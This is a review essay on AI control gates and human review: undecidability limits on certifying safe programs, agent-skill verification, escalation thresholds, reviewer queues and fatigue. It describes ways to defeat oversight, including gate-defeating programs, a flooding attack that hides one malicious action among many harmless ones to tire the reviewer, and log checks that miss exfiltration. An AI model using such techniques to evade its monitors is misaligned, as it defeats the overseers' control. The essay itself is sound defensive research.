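Even a perfect specification leaves some programs that a gate can't clear. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gate that decides whether each may run. The gate can read the code and test it for any length of time. The rule is that a program must never perform one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe.

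The gate has two rulebooks, one for allowed programs and one for forbidden ones. A rulebook is checkable if every program it covers has a certificate that a fixed procedure can verify in finite time, though finding the certificate may take much longer. A complete rulebook exists for forbidden programs. If a program opens the safe at step 500, the number 500 is the certificate, because anyone can run the program for 500 steps and see the safe open.

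For safe programs, no complete rulebook exists. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program M and write a new program that first runs M in isolation and then, if M halts, opens the safe.
2. The new program is safe exactly when M never halts.
3. Suppose a checkable rulebook had a certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one. For any M, we could alternate between running M for one more step and checking one more possible certificate for the new program. Either M would eventually halt or a certificate would turn up.
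4. This would tell us, for every program M, whether it halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this, so the rulebook can't exist.

M can be a search for a solution to a puzzle, in which case the new program is safe only if the puzzle has no solution. One of Pérez-Acle's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. The program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds an even number that is not such a sum. The program is short and readable, and it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true.

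Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but these tests don't show what it will do later. If somebody proves the conjecture, the proof will serve as a certificate and the gate can admit this program, but other programs like it will still lack a proof.

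Adding more rules does not solve the problem, because for any sound rulebook, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, one can write a safe program that it can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't certify this program, since the certificate would cause the violation. The search therefore never succeeds and the safe stays closed, which makes the program safe. The program is longer than the code of the rulebook's verifier by only a roughly constant amount.

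Pérez-Acle also analyses a confidentiality rule and a rule that every request must eventually receive an answer. These are harder to check than the prohibition:

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
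| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but checking can take about T steps |

The reason in each case is that a certificate can establish only what can be settled from a finite record. Once the safe has been opened, the record can show that it was. But a request that has gone unanswered for a year might be answered tomorrow, and a million answered requests don't establish that the next one will be answered.

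The proof for the prohibition comes from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016). Their program HaltHarm runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans if the computation halts, so a method that could always predict harm could also solve the halting problem. They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, which they assume can run any program on any input. But they define containment as blocking a machine when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise, so their proof does not rule out a gate that also blocks some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions would leave a superintelligence useful for problems like epidemics and climate change.

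### What a gate can still guarantee

One way to restrict programs is to stop each one after T steps. A gate can then always find out whether a program opens the safe by running it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. We might hope that a clever gate could find out faster by reading the code.

Pérez-Acle proves that no gate can do this for every program and always be right. A program can run the gate's checking method on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict predicts. It opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Any verdict that leaves the program enough time to act is therefore wrong. An always-correct checker needs T steps for this program, up to a constant factor, although the program's length grows only with the logarithm of T.

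The same argument applies to real computers, which have finite memory. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m states, so in principle one can check it completely by running it until a state repeats. For some programs, a checker that is always correct needs on the order of 2^m steps. For a program with just 100 bits of memory, that would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

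A gate can avoid the problem if it does not have to classify every program. Let P be the set of programs that comply with the rule, O the set of programs the gate is obliged to admit, and A the set it actually admits. The gate meets its obligations and admits nothing forbidden when

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A gate that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some set A between O and P is decidable, meaning a procedure can determine in finite time whether any given program belongs to A. If the gate may never reach a verdict on some programs, it is enough that every member of A has a certificate.

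Several existing systems admit a program only if it is proved safe. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some that are harmless. With proof-carrying code, each program must come with its own proof, and the gate only checks it.

Such caution excludes useful programs. To measure how many, Pérez-Acle classified every possible system of a simple kind with three, four or five states. A gate that rejected every system containing the forbidden operation, even those that never reached it, admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe three-state systems but only 47.3 per cent of the safe five-state systems.

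All these theorems concern the worst case, and they don't give the probability that a real agent will defeat a real gate. To see how often ordinary programs are unsafe, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and found that only 1.6 per cent were. An 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent of them, and tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

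Longer tests helped less with confidentiality. Tests of any length still wrongly rejected up to 0.37 per cent of compliant programs. The two runs of each rejected program published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so their outputs never matched when the test compared them.

Programs written to defeat the gate gave a very different result. Pérez-Acle generated one such program for each of eight checking methods, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The method that used the whole time limit was always right, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time. One of the seven rejects any program whose code mentions the forbidden operation, so it wrongly refused a program that would have done nothing. That error is much less serious than approving a program that performs the operation.

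Neither the random programs nor the purpose-built opponents resemble the code that AI agents usually write. The results for random programs are most relevant to an agent that makes honest mistakes. The experiment with purpose-built opponents is closer to the case of an agent that can read the gate's code and is trying to get past it.

### Can a person clear the programs that a gate cannot?

If a reviewer must support each approval with evidence that a machine can check, the theorem applies to the reviewer too. If no evidence is required, the reviewer can approve the Goldbach program, but only as a guess. Pérez-Acle notes that an oracle that answers every halting question would make exact rules for the prohibition possible. A designer could model the reviewer as such an oracle, but there is no reason to think that people have this ability. Mathematicians have worked on Goldbach's conjecture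 since the eighteenth century without settling it.

A reviewer can still help by asking for a different program that a gate can check. Suppose the assistant submits the Goldbach program because a user wants to test the conjecture. The reviewer can refuse it and ask for a version that stops at one million. A gate can check that version by running it to the end in a sandbox, and the user may be just as happy with it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns verdicts on the original program.

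The reviewer, or whoever has authority over the rules, can also change the rule. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a program can visibly fulfil, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A finite record can confirm that it did so. But the new rule doesn't ensure the same thing as the old one, since a program can publish the statement and then open the safe. Someone has to decide whether the new rule is an acceptable substitute. Another option is to run the program under a monitor that blocks the forbidden operation, here opening the safe, when the program attempts it.

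Finally, a person can accept the risk. They might reason that the Goldbach program will run for only an hour and won't get beyond the numbers mathematicians have already checked. If they can establish this precisely, the argument becomes a certificate for a time-limited rule. Otherwise, they are judging how likely a violation is and how much damage it would do.

These decisions set the two bounds in the formula O ⊆ A ⊆ P. People choose P when they decide what to forbid, and O when they decide which work the gate must never obstruct. Software can then search for a suitable A. If people insist that the gate admit every safe program, so that O equals P, no suitable gate exists for the prohibition, and they have to give something up. The theorem can't help them choose P well, because Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is a specified event that may or may not be harmful.

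### An aircraft part with a proof obligation

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, offers a way to divide work between gates and people. The framework splits an engineering project into small units and keeps a record for each one. The record contains the requirement, the way it will be checked, the fallback if the check fails, and the evidence that the arrangement is ready for use. Some units use no AI output at all, either because an established tool already does the job or because people do it. Where AI may contribute, the guarantee depends on who or what decides:

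| Decision by | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| An exact automated check | Every admitted item satisfies the approved specification, if the check is sound |
| A statistical gate | The error rate among admitted items is below a stated limit, with stated confidence |
| An authorised person | A named person made or accepted the item, and the record shows what AI contributed |

The guarantee for the person is procedural. It establishes who released the item and on what recorded grounds, but not how likely that person was to be right. Tan deliberately does not rank the guarantees on a single scale.

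The framework also separates two ways an automated check can fail. The check may implement the specification incorrectly, which engineers can sometimes rule out by proof, or the specification may not capture the requirement. When the requirement is in ordinary language, a proof generally can't rule out the second failure, and Tan assigns the final decision to an authorised person. Tan stresses that this person's approval doesn't prove the specification is right.

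A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a sound gate admits a share a of AI-produced items and sends the rest to a fallback that works as well as the old process. Let q be the old process's error rate on the admitted cases, and γ the share of admitted items that satisfy the specification but not the real requirement. The change in the overall success rate is then

a × (q − γ).

In an invented example where the gate admits 80 per cent of items and q is 5 per cent, the success rate rises by 2.4 percentage points if γ is 2 per cent, but falls by 0.8 points if γ is 6 per cent, even though the gate never makes a mistake about the specification. Tan warns that γ may be difficult or impossible to estimate, and that the formula applies only to work that recurs.

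Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing, and divided the work into 17 units. In one unit, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program to generate the spar's geometry, and an automated gate measured the result. Before the run, Tan had tested the gate on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs that it had to reject. The AI's first attempt passed all 23 checks. Tan then reviewed whether the geometry suited the analysis, which the gate had not checked.

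To calculate stress, the software divides the spar into a mesh of small elements, and engineers refine the mesh to see whether the answer stops changing much. Tan had decided in advance that the stress had to be below a limit and could change by no more than 5 per cent between the medium and fine meshes. In the flange, one of the spar's load-bearing strips, the stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9 per cent. The higher figure was only about half the limit of 469, but the change was too large, so the software did not return a pass and the case went to human judgement.

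The result also exposed a gap in the rule. Tan had expected misleading peaks near the clamped end of the spar and had excluded that region from the measurement, but the highest remaining stress appeared at the opposite end, where the model applied the load. A later check found that the stress in the middle of the flange changed by only about 0.2 per cent, which suggests that the problem was confined to the ends. Tan left the rule and the verdict as they were, since changing the rule after seeing the result would have defeated its purpose.

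Here the faulty specification led to an escalation, so a person found out about it. If a specification is too lenient, the gate admits the item without alerting anyone. The study also can't show whether the human part worked well, because Tan designed the framework, approved the rules and made the final judgements, and ran the workflow only once.

### Verification that decides when to ask

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, applies a similar division to "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load. Metere argues that a person who must approve every irreversible action will soon approve everything without looking. In this design, the number of approval requests therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has verified the skill beforehand.

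| Verification level | Basis | When the software consults a person about an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Always |
| Declared | A trusted signer attests that the skill's effects stay within a list | When the action is not on the list |
| Tested | The attestation, plus a test with agents that try to cause damage | As for "declared" |
| Formal | A machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within the list | As for "declared" |

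An action is irreversible if the software can't undo it by itself, such as sending an email. If the operator chooses to have a person answer the requests and that person doesn't reply in time, the software refuses the action. The agent can't raise a skill's verification level during a session, and any edit to a skill needs approval.

The design specifies the human role more precisely than most, but it contradicts itself on an important point. In one passage, the gate denies any action missing from the skill's list, while in another, such actions are sent for a decision that may involve a person. A developer would have to resolve this before building the gate.

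The test for the third level checks that every irreversible change matches an approved action in the log, and that every action the log records as completed matches a real change. Metere ran the test 5,400 times with no planted fault and 21,600 times with one, such as a change that bypassed the gate, and it gave the right answer every time. The planted faults were all mismatches of the kind that the test detects by definition, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

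The comparison covers the type of action and its target, but not the content. If a person approves a change to a file and the agent writes something malicious in it, the log still matches. The comparison also misses an agent that reads confidential data and secretly sends it elsewhere. In the repeated runs, the gate approved every request, so an agent could delete every file and pass, provided the log recorded each deletion. The test shows that the log is accurate, but a person still has to judge whether the skill should have permission to delete those files.

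Metere describes the formal level as "aspirational". For now, the design reduces the number of questions mainly by having the signer examine the skill once, so that others need not examine each action. This may be a good use of human attention, but one careless attestation can affect every later session that uses the skill.

### When checking means doing the work again

Both designs assume that checking a result is easier than producing it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that this assumption often fails for general-purpose AI, with policing as its main example. A purpose-built tool might give an officer a risk score with a known error rate. The officer does not have to redo the calculation, and can add case knowledge that the tool lacks.

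A language model that summarises the evidence does the officer's analytical work. To find an error in the summary, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. Relins and Birks conclude that human review and the promised time savings are incompatible for such tasks, because a meaningful check "means replicating the very work the system was introduced to perform".

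This is too strong as a general claim. Many results are hard to find but easy to check, and certificates use this difference. A small proof-checker can confirm a long proof without repeating the search for it, and Tan's gate could measure the spar without designing one. In such cases, a reviewer can rely on the certificate and focus on whether the specification is right. Writing a specification may take longer than checking one result, but people can reuse it.

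Certificates help much less with the summary. Suppose a model condenses a 200-page case file into two pages. Software can check that every quotation appears in the file and that the dates match, and it could even check that the summary mentions every witness. But the summary may mention a witness and leave out the one sentence in which that witness gave the suspect an alibi. To certify that nothing relevant is missing, somebody would first have to define "relevant" for this case, which would probably require reading the file.

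Relins and Birks make the same point about open-ended text in general. Such text can mislead even when every statement in it is true, because the model has omitted or overemphasised some of the evidence. They add that people often have no agreed standard of success for such work. Even where a mechanical test exists, it may not be enough. They cite an evaluation by Rein in which AI-written code that passed its automatic tests was frequently still unfit for use. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed evaluation methods for specific policing tasks.

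Tan's framework suggests a compromise that splits a report into parts. Software checks the figures against their sources, and a person judges whether the report is complete and clear. This saves the person some work, but judging completeness still requires knowledge of the sources. Tan also warns that if a reviewer looks only at what the software leaves over, nobody checks for material missing from both parts. If the software checks the quotations in the police summary and the officer is asked only whether it reads clearly, neither check catches the missing alibi.

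## Which actions, and how many, should the gate send to a person?

For most of an agent's actions, a gate has only an estimate of how likely the action is to cause harm, with no proof that it is safe or unsafe. The gate's designer must decide which estimates are low enough to allow the action, which are high enough to block it, and which should send it to a reviewer. The best choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be, the reviewer's error rates, and the number of cases already waiting.

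### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to two 1970 papers, one by Chow and one by Hellman. A classifier with a reject option may decline to classify a case. In the simplest version, the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a mistake, and a fixed amount c for declining.

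Let p be the probability that an action is harmful. Allowing it has an expected loss of p, blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − p, and declining to decide has a loss of c. Declining has the lowest expected loss when p lies between c and 1 − c, which is Chow's rule for two classes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier decides alone only if p is below 20 per cent or above 80 per cent. If c is above 0.5, declining is never the best choice, because tossing a coin would have a lower expected loss.

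Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every declined case, regardless of who receives it or what they do with it. Learning to defer drops this simplification. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) penalises the system for the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the expert's mistakes on the cases it hands over. This can change which cases are worth escalating. Escalating a command gains nothing if neither the gate nor the reviewer can judge it reliably, but it may still be worthwhile when the gate is fairly confident if the reviewer is almost never wrong about that kind of command.

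The system therefore needs to estimate how likely the person is to be right about a given case. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that models trained with Mozannar and Sontag's method estimate this badly. If there are several reviewers, the system needs an estimate for each. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) presents a system that predicts how likely each reviewer is to decide a case correctly, then assigns cases to get as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding anyone's workload.

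According to *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), escalating a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on those cases. The paper's software predicts whether a river is too warm for salmon. On one set of escalated days, it was right about 93 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who was right 90 per cent of the time lowered accuracy. But accuracy gives a missed danger and a false alarm the same weight, which a safety gate usually shouldn't do.

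### Deriving the two thresholds

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies the same kind of two-threshold policy as *Agent Control Protocol*, with a person deciding the cases between the thresholds. It looks for the thresholds that give the best results within a fixed review budget.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases whose scores clustered near 0 and 1. When people reviewed 20 per cent of the cases, the best F1 score was about 0.93. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases found. Further reviews helped less and less. To be right as often as possible, the gate should send people the cases with scores closest to 0.5.

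This version assumes that reviewers are perfect, and it gives all mistakes the same weight. Muric and Minton leave both extensions to future work, but neither is difficult. Let M be the cost of a miss, B the cost of a wrong block and R the cost of a review. Let m be the reviewer's miss rate and f their false alarm rate. The expected costs are:

allow: pM

block: (1 − p)B

escalate: R + pmM + (1 − p)fB

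The escalation cost has three parts: the review itself, the harmful actions that the reviewer approves, and the harmless ones that the reviewer refuses. Escalating is cheaper than allowing when p is above

p_low = (R + fB) / ((1 − m)M + fB)

and cheaper than blocking when p is below

p_high = ((1 − f)B − R) / (mM + (1 − f)B).

Suppose that a miss costs 1,000, a wrong block 10 and a review 1, and that the reviewer misses 20 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of harmless ones (all invented figures). Escalation then has the lowest expected cost when p, the probability that an action is harmful, is between 0.19 and 4.1 per cent. The table shows the expected costs for three actions, and its last column assumes a much less attentive reviewer.

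| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Escalate, reviewer misses 20% | Escalate, reviewer misses 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 9.99 | 1.70 | 2.36 |
| 1% | 10.00 | 9.90 | 3.50 | 10.10 |
| 10% | 100.00 | 9.00 | 21.45 | 87.45 |

The upper threshold is low because this reviewer approves one harmful action in five, and each of those approvals carries a loss of 1,000, while a wrong block carries a loss of only 10. The gate should therefore block an action with a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm, even though it may seem like one a person should review. If the reviewer were perfect, escalation would be the best choice for any action with a 0.1 to 90 per cent chance of causing serious harm. Reviewer error therefore affects the top of the band much more than the bottom, and a designer who assumes a perfect reviewer will escalate many actions that the gate should block.

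The last column is closer to how people have performed in practice, since paid testers in a trial by Anthropic caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. With a miss rate of 86 per cent, escalating is better than allowing only if p is above 1.07 per cent, and better than blocking only if p is below 0.98 per cent. No action meets both conditions, so the gate should never send the reviewer anything. It should allow actions with p below about 1 per cent and block the rest.

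More generally, there is a band only if

(1 − m − f) × MB/(M + B) > R.

The first factor is the reviewer's catch rate minus their false alarm rate, which is zero for someone who approves and refuses at random. The second is the expected loss from acting without a reviewer when allowing and blocking have equal expected losses, which is when advice is most valuable. In the example this loss is 9.9, so the catch rate must exceed the false alarm rate by at least 10.1 percentage points. The inattentive reviewer falls short, with a difference of 9 points.

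That failure is narrow and depends on the losses assigned to each mistake. If a wrong block carried a loss of 100 instead of 10, perhaps because it stopped an urgent repair, it would be worth asking even this reviewer about actions with a 4.1 to 9.8 per cent chance of harm. A low catch rate alone therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is useless.

Yu and colleagues prove that when reviewers lack time for every action in the band, the gate should escalate those with the largest expected saving over the best automatic decision. With the attentive reviewer, the saving peaks at 6.4 when p is about 1 per cent. Escalating an action at 2 per cent saves 4.3, so it should take priority over one at 0.5 per cent, which saves 2.5. An action at 50 per cent should not go to the reviewer at all, although it would go first if the aim were accuracy.

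### What happens when reviewers cannot keep up

The proof assumes that reviewing one action has no effect on the others, but reviewers have limited time. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for turning legal and company rules into checks on a running agent, models the reviewers as a queue. Escalations arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each of c reviewers completes an average of μ cases per hour. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. The mean wait before a review begins is

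W = P_wait / (cμ − λ).

P_wait is the probability that a new case has to wait at all. It comes from the Erlang-C formula, a standard result in queueing theory. With a = λ/μ,

P_wait = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a).

Suppose 20 escalations arrive per hour and each takes five minutes to review, so μ is 12 and a is 1.67. For two reviewers, X is 8.33 and P_wait is 8.33/(1 + 1.67 + 8.33), or 0.76. Together they can complete 24 cases an hour, 4 more than arrive, so the mean wait is 0.76/4 hours, or about 11 minutes. The table gives results for other workloads.

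| Escalations per hour | Reviewers | Mean wait | Share waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 minute | 2% |
| 19 | 2 | 8 minutes | 30% |
| 20 | 2 | 11 minutes | 39% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 minute | 2% |
| 24 | 2 | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

At 24 escalations an hour, two reviewers have just enough capacity in theory, but they never catch up because they can't recover the time they spend idle during quiet spells.

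Besanson compares the wait with the reversibility window. In his example, an agent that buys supplies must hold any order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds while a manager decides. If the manager doesn't decide in time, the software refuses the order. He argues that letting the order through by default would make escalation useless when the load is heaviest.

He treats escalation as ineffective if the mean wait is longer than the window. A shorter mean wait doesn't make it effective, however. At 19 escalations an hour, the mean wait is 8 minutes, inside the ten-minute window, but 30 per cent of cases wait longer than that. Under default-deny, the software would refuse these orders without anyone having looked at them. (The true share would be somewhat lower, since refused orders leave the queue and shorten it for the rest.)

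These refusals raise the lower threshold. Suppose that 39 per cent of escalations time out and the software blocks them at no review cost. The expected cost of escalating is then 39 per cent of the cost of blocking plus 61 per cent of the cost of a review and its errors. In the earlier example, the lower threshold rises from 0.19 to 0.55 per cent. The upper threshold stays at 4.1 per cent, because a mixture of blocking and reviewing costs less than blocking alone exactly when reviewing costs less than blocking. The narrower band sends fewer cases to the queue, which reduces the time-outs, so a designer has to work out the thresholds and the staffing together.

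Besanson also suggests telling the agent the rules in advance, so that it proposes fewer actions that need review. If this cut escalations from 20 to 10 an hour, the mean wait with two reviewers would be about 1 minute, as short as if a third had been hired instead. The formula probably understates waits in real pipelines, because it assumes that escalations arrive independently, and an agent that keeps running into the same rule can produce dozens within minutes.

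### Thresholds that move with the backlog

A gate can also adjust its thresholds as the queue changes. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) derive the best policy for a system that either decides a case automatically or escalates it. The system should escalate when the expected cost of an automatic decision is at least the review fee plus a "shadow price", which is the cost of the delay that one more case causes for the others. They prove that the shadow price rises with the backlog, so the threshold for escalation rises too. If the software becomes less reliable, the threshold should fall, provided the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

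Their simulation shows why the shadow price is necessary. Ten items of online content arrive each minute, each with a risk score s between 0 and 1. Deciding an item automatically carries an average loss of 50s², or 100s² while the software is unreliable, and a review carries a loss of 2. Without a shadow price, the system would escalate every item with a score above 0.2 even when the software is reliable, because 50 × 0.2² equals the review's loss of 2. That is about 66 per cent of the items, or 6.6 a minute.

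Five reviewers who each complete 1.2 items a minute can handle 6 a minute. Escalations would arrive faster than that, so the backlog would grow without limit. Wang and Rachev put the capacity at 7.5, apparently through an arithmetic error, and the queue would be stable at that rate. A shadow price of 6, an invented figure, would raise the threshold to 0.4 and reduce escalations to about 2.3 a minute.

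In the simulation, the best policy had an average cost of 26.05, compared with 58.37 for a fixed threshold. A policy that adjusted to the queue but not to changes in reliability averaged 27.00, so nearly all of the reduction came from adjusting to the queue. But the fixed threshold was a weak baseline, because it left an average of only 0.22 items with the five reviewers, who must have been idle most of the time.

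Wang and Rachev prove that if actions too risky to decide automatically arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, no threshold can keep the system within its safety limit without letting the queue grow forever. The only remedies are more reviewers or fewer such actions.

Hiring may not keep pace with the review load for long. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines this load as the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. If the load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity only by a constant amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity. With load growing at 30 per cent a year and no further hiring, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. Naito is mainly concerned with patent offices, courts and academic journals, which can't easily control how much people submit, but a company that runs its own agents can slow them down.

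### Reviewers who tire

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers always decide correctly, however many cases they have seen, so in their model escalating too much causes delay but no additional errors. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops this assumption. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50.

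In their model, a person's accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire. One of their example curves, for a session of 100 cases, starts at 90 per cent, reaches 100 per cent after 5 reviews, drops to 85 per cent by about the 38th and levels off near 70 per cent. Only cases the person reviews add to fatigue, and the person recovers between sessions but not during them.

Zhang and colleagues trained software to decide whether a classifier or a person should judge each case, based on the case and how many the person had already reviewed. On four image datasets, the software was more accurate than methods that assumed constant human performance. But the people were simulated, and their error rate depended only on workload, so a tired expert was as likely to get an easy image wrong as a hard one.

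Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to AI agents. Turan's gate gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows it if the score is below a threshold and otherwise escalates it. The reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, catches 60 per cent of dangerous actions at the 45th and only 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

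Turan wrote and labelled 125 actions for a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. He considered 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 unacceptable, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest. The scores separated safe from dangerous actions so poorly that the gate had to escalate nearly everything to catch every dangerous action. If the reviewer never tired or made mistakes, escalating nearly everything would also have produced the smallest loss.

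With a reviewer who tires, the safest policy escalates less:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A gate that escalates too few actions lets dangerous ones through, while one that escalates too many uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless actions before the dangerous ones arrive. Turan notes that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Anthropic's testers also became less reliable as a session went on, but they were far from perfect even at the start.

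The figures of 64 and 72 per cent are unlikely to apply elsewhere. Two thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, while most of a coding agent's actions are routine. His gate also can't block anything. A gate that could block the most obviously dangerous actions by itself would leave fewer for the reviewer to check.

The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, adding less risky ones at the end could not weaken the earlier reviews, so escalating everything would be safest. A gate that handles actions as they arrive usually can't sort them this way, because it doesn't know what the agent will propose next.

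Fatigue makes a review cost more than the reviewer's time. In Turan's model, each review beyond the reviewer's capacity lowers the catch rate on later ones by 2 percentage points until the rate reaches the floor. Suppose 30 more escalations follow, each with a 1 per cent chance of harm and a cost of 1,000 if the harm is missed. One extra review then adds 30 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 6 to the expected cost. Adding this to the review fee in the earlier example raises R from 1 to 7, which shrinks the escalation band from 0.19–4.1 per cent to 0.94–1.19 per cent, even if the reviewer's miss rate at that moment is still only 20 per cent.

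An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated the attack on a reviewer with a capacity of 25. A cautious gate escalated 88 per cent of harmless actions, so 50 harmless actions produced 44 reviews, and the attack succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. A gate with a higher threshold escalated only 26 per cent, so the attack kept failing until there were about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80 per cent of the time against either gate. Turan assumed that the gate escalates the malicious action, which becomes less certain as the threshold rises.

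### Measured inputs and assumed ones

The calculations are exact, but most of their inputs are not measurements:

| Input | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|
| Probability of harm | The gate's own score, which Muric and Minton assume to be exact |
| Cost of each mistake | The designer's choice: a miss costs 100 reviews for Yu and colleagues, and 5 or 50 false alarms for Turan |
| Reviewer's error rates | Measured by Anthropic for one kind of planted command; assumed in the models |
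| Arrival rate and review time | Assumed here and by Wang and Rachev, but a running pipeline's logs can supply them |
| Effect of fatigue | Assumed by Turan; based by Zhang and colleagues on psychological research, with parameters they chose |

People may also disagree about what counts as harmful. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less. In either case, a probability of harm has no clear meaning until someone decides which standard applies.

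Even with an agreed standard, the thresholds work only if the gate is calibrated. For example, of the actions it gives a 1 per cent probability of being harmful, about 1 per cent should be harmful. Turan's risk scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated, and he did not test whether they are.

Suppose a gate ranks actions perfectly, and so passes any test of ranking alone, but reports one fifth of the true probability. Its thresholds of 0.19 and 4.1 per cent then correspond to true probabilities of 0.94 and 20 per cent. It allows an action with a true probability of 0.75 per cent, for an expected loss of 7.5, when escalating would give an expected loss of 3.0. It escalates an action with a true probability of 10 per cent, for an expected loss of 21.45, when blocking would give an expected loss of 9.

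Such errors occur in practice. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Two of the most accurate, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable confidence estimates than the best-calibrated model, LLaDA-Guard. Even LLaDA-Guard's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 8.75 percentage points, more than twice the width of the escalation band in the example. The gap may be smaller for very low probabilities, which an average would not reveal. The study also counted mistakes made with over 90 per cent confidence. A gate that escalates only uncertain cases would never send these to a reviewer.

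Low thresholds are also hard to check. If 1,000 actions each have a true 0.19 per cent chance of being harmful, about two will be harmful. A designer who finds two can't rule out that the real rate is half or double that, and would need many thousands of labelled actions to do so.

Yu and colleagues had this problem in their river study. In their main scenario, failing to predict a dangerously warm day carried a penalty of 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. So when the software predicted a safe day, a perfect reviewer was worth consulting if the chance of error was above 1 per cent. They trained a second model on 1,195 past days to estimate this chance from six kinds of evidence. It ranked the software's errors slightly better than the software's own confidence did, but it sent 44 per cent of days to review and had an average penalty of 0.567 per day. Chow's rule, applied to the software's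 own confidence, sent 31 per cent and had an average penalty of 0.416.

Hendrickx and colleagues warn against using Chow's rule when the probabilities are only estimates. They prefer to set the threshold using the trade-off between catches and false alarms in real data. The river study shows that a more elaborate risk estimate can make escalation worse. It doesn't refute the advice from Hendrickx and colleagues, though, because neither approach was consistently better when Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other prediction models.

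Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar data. Yu and colleagues added a check that raises the estimated chance of error to at least 50 per cent when the data look unlike the training data. At ten other river stations, the check flagged every day, so people had to review everything. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time.

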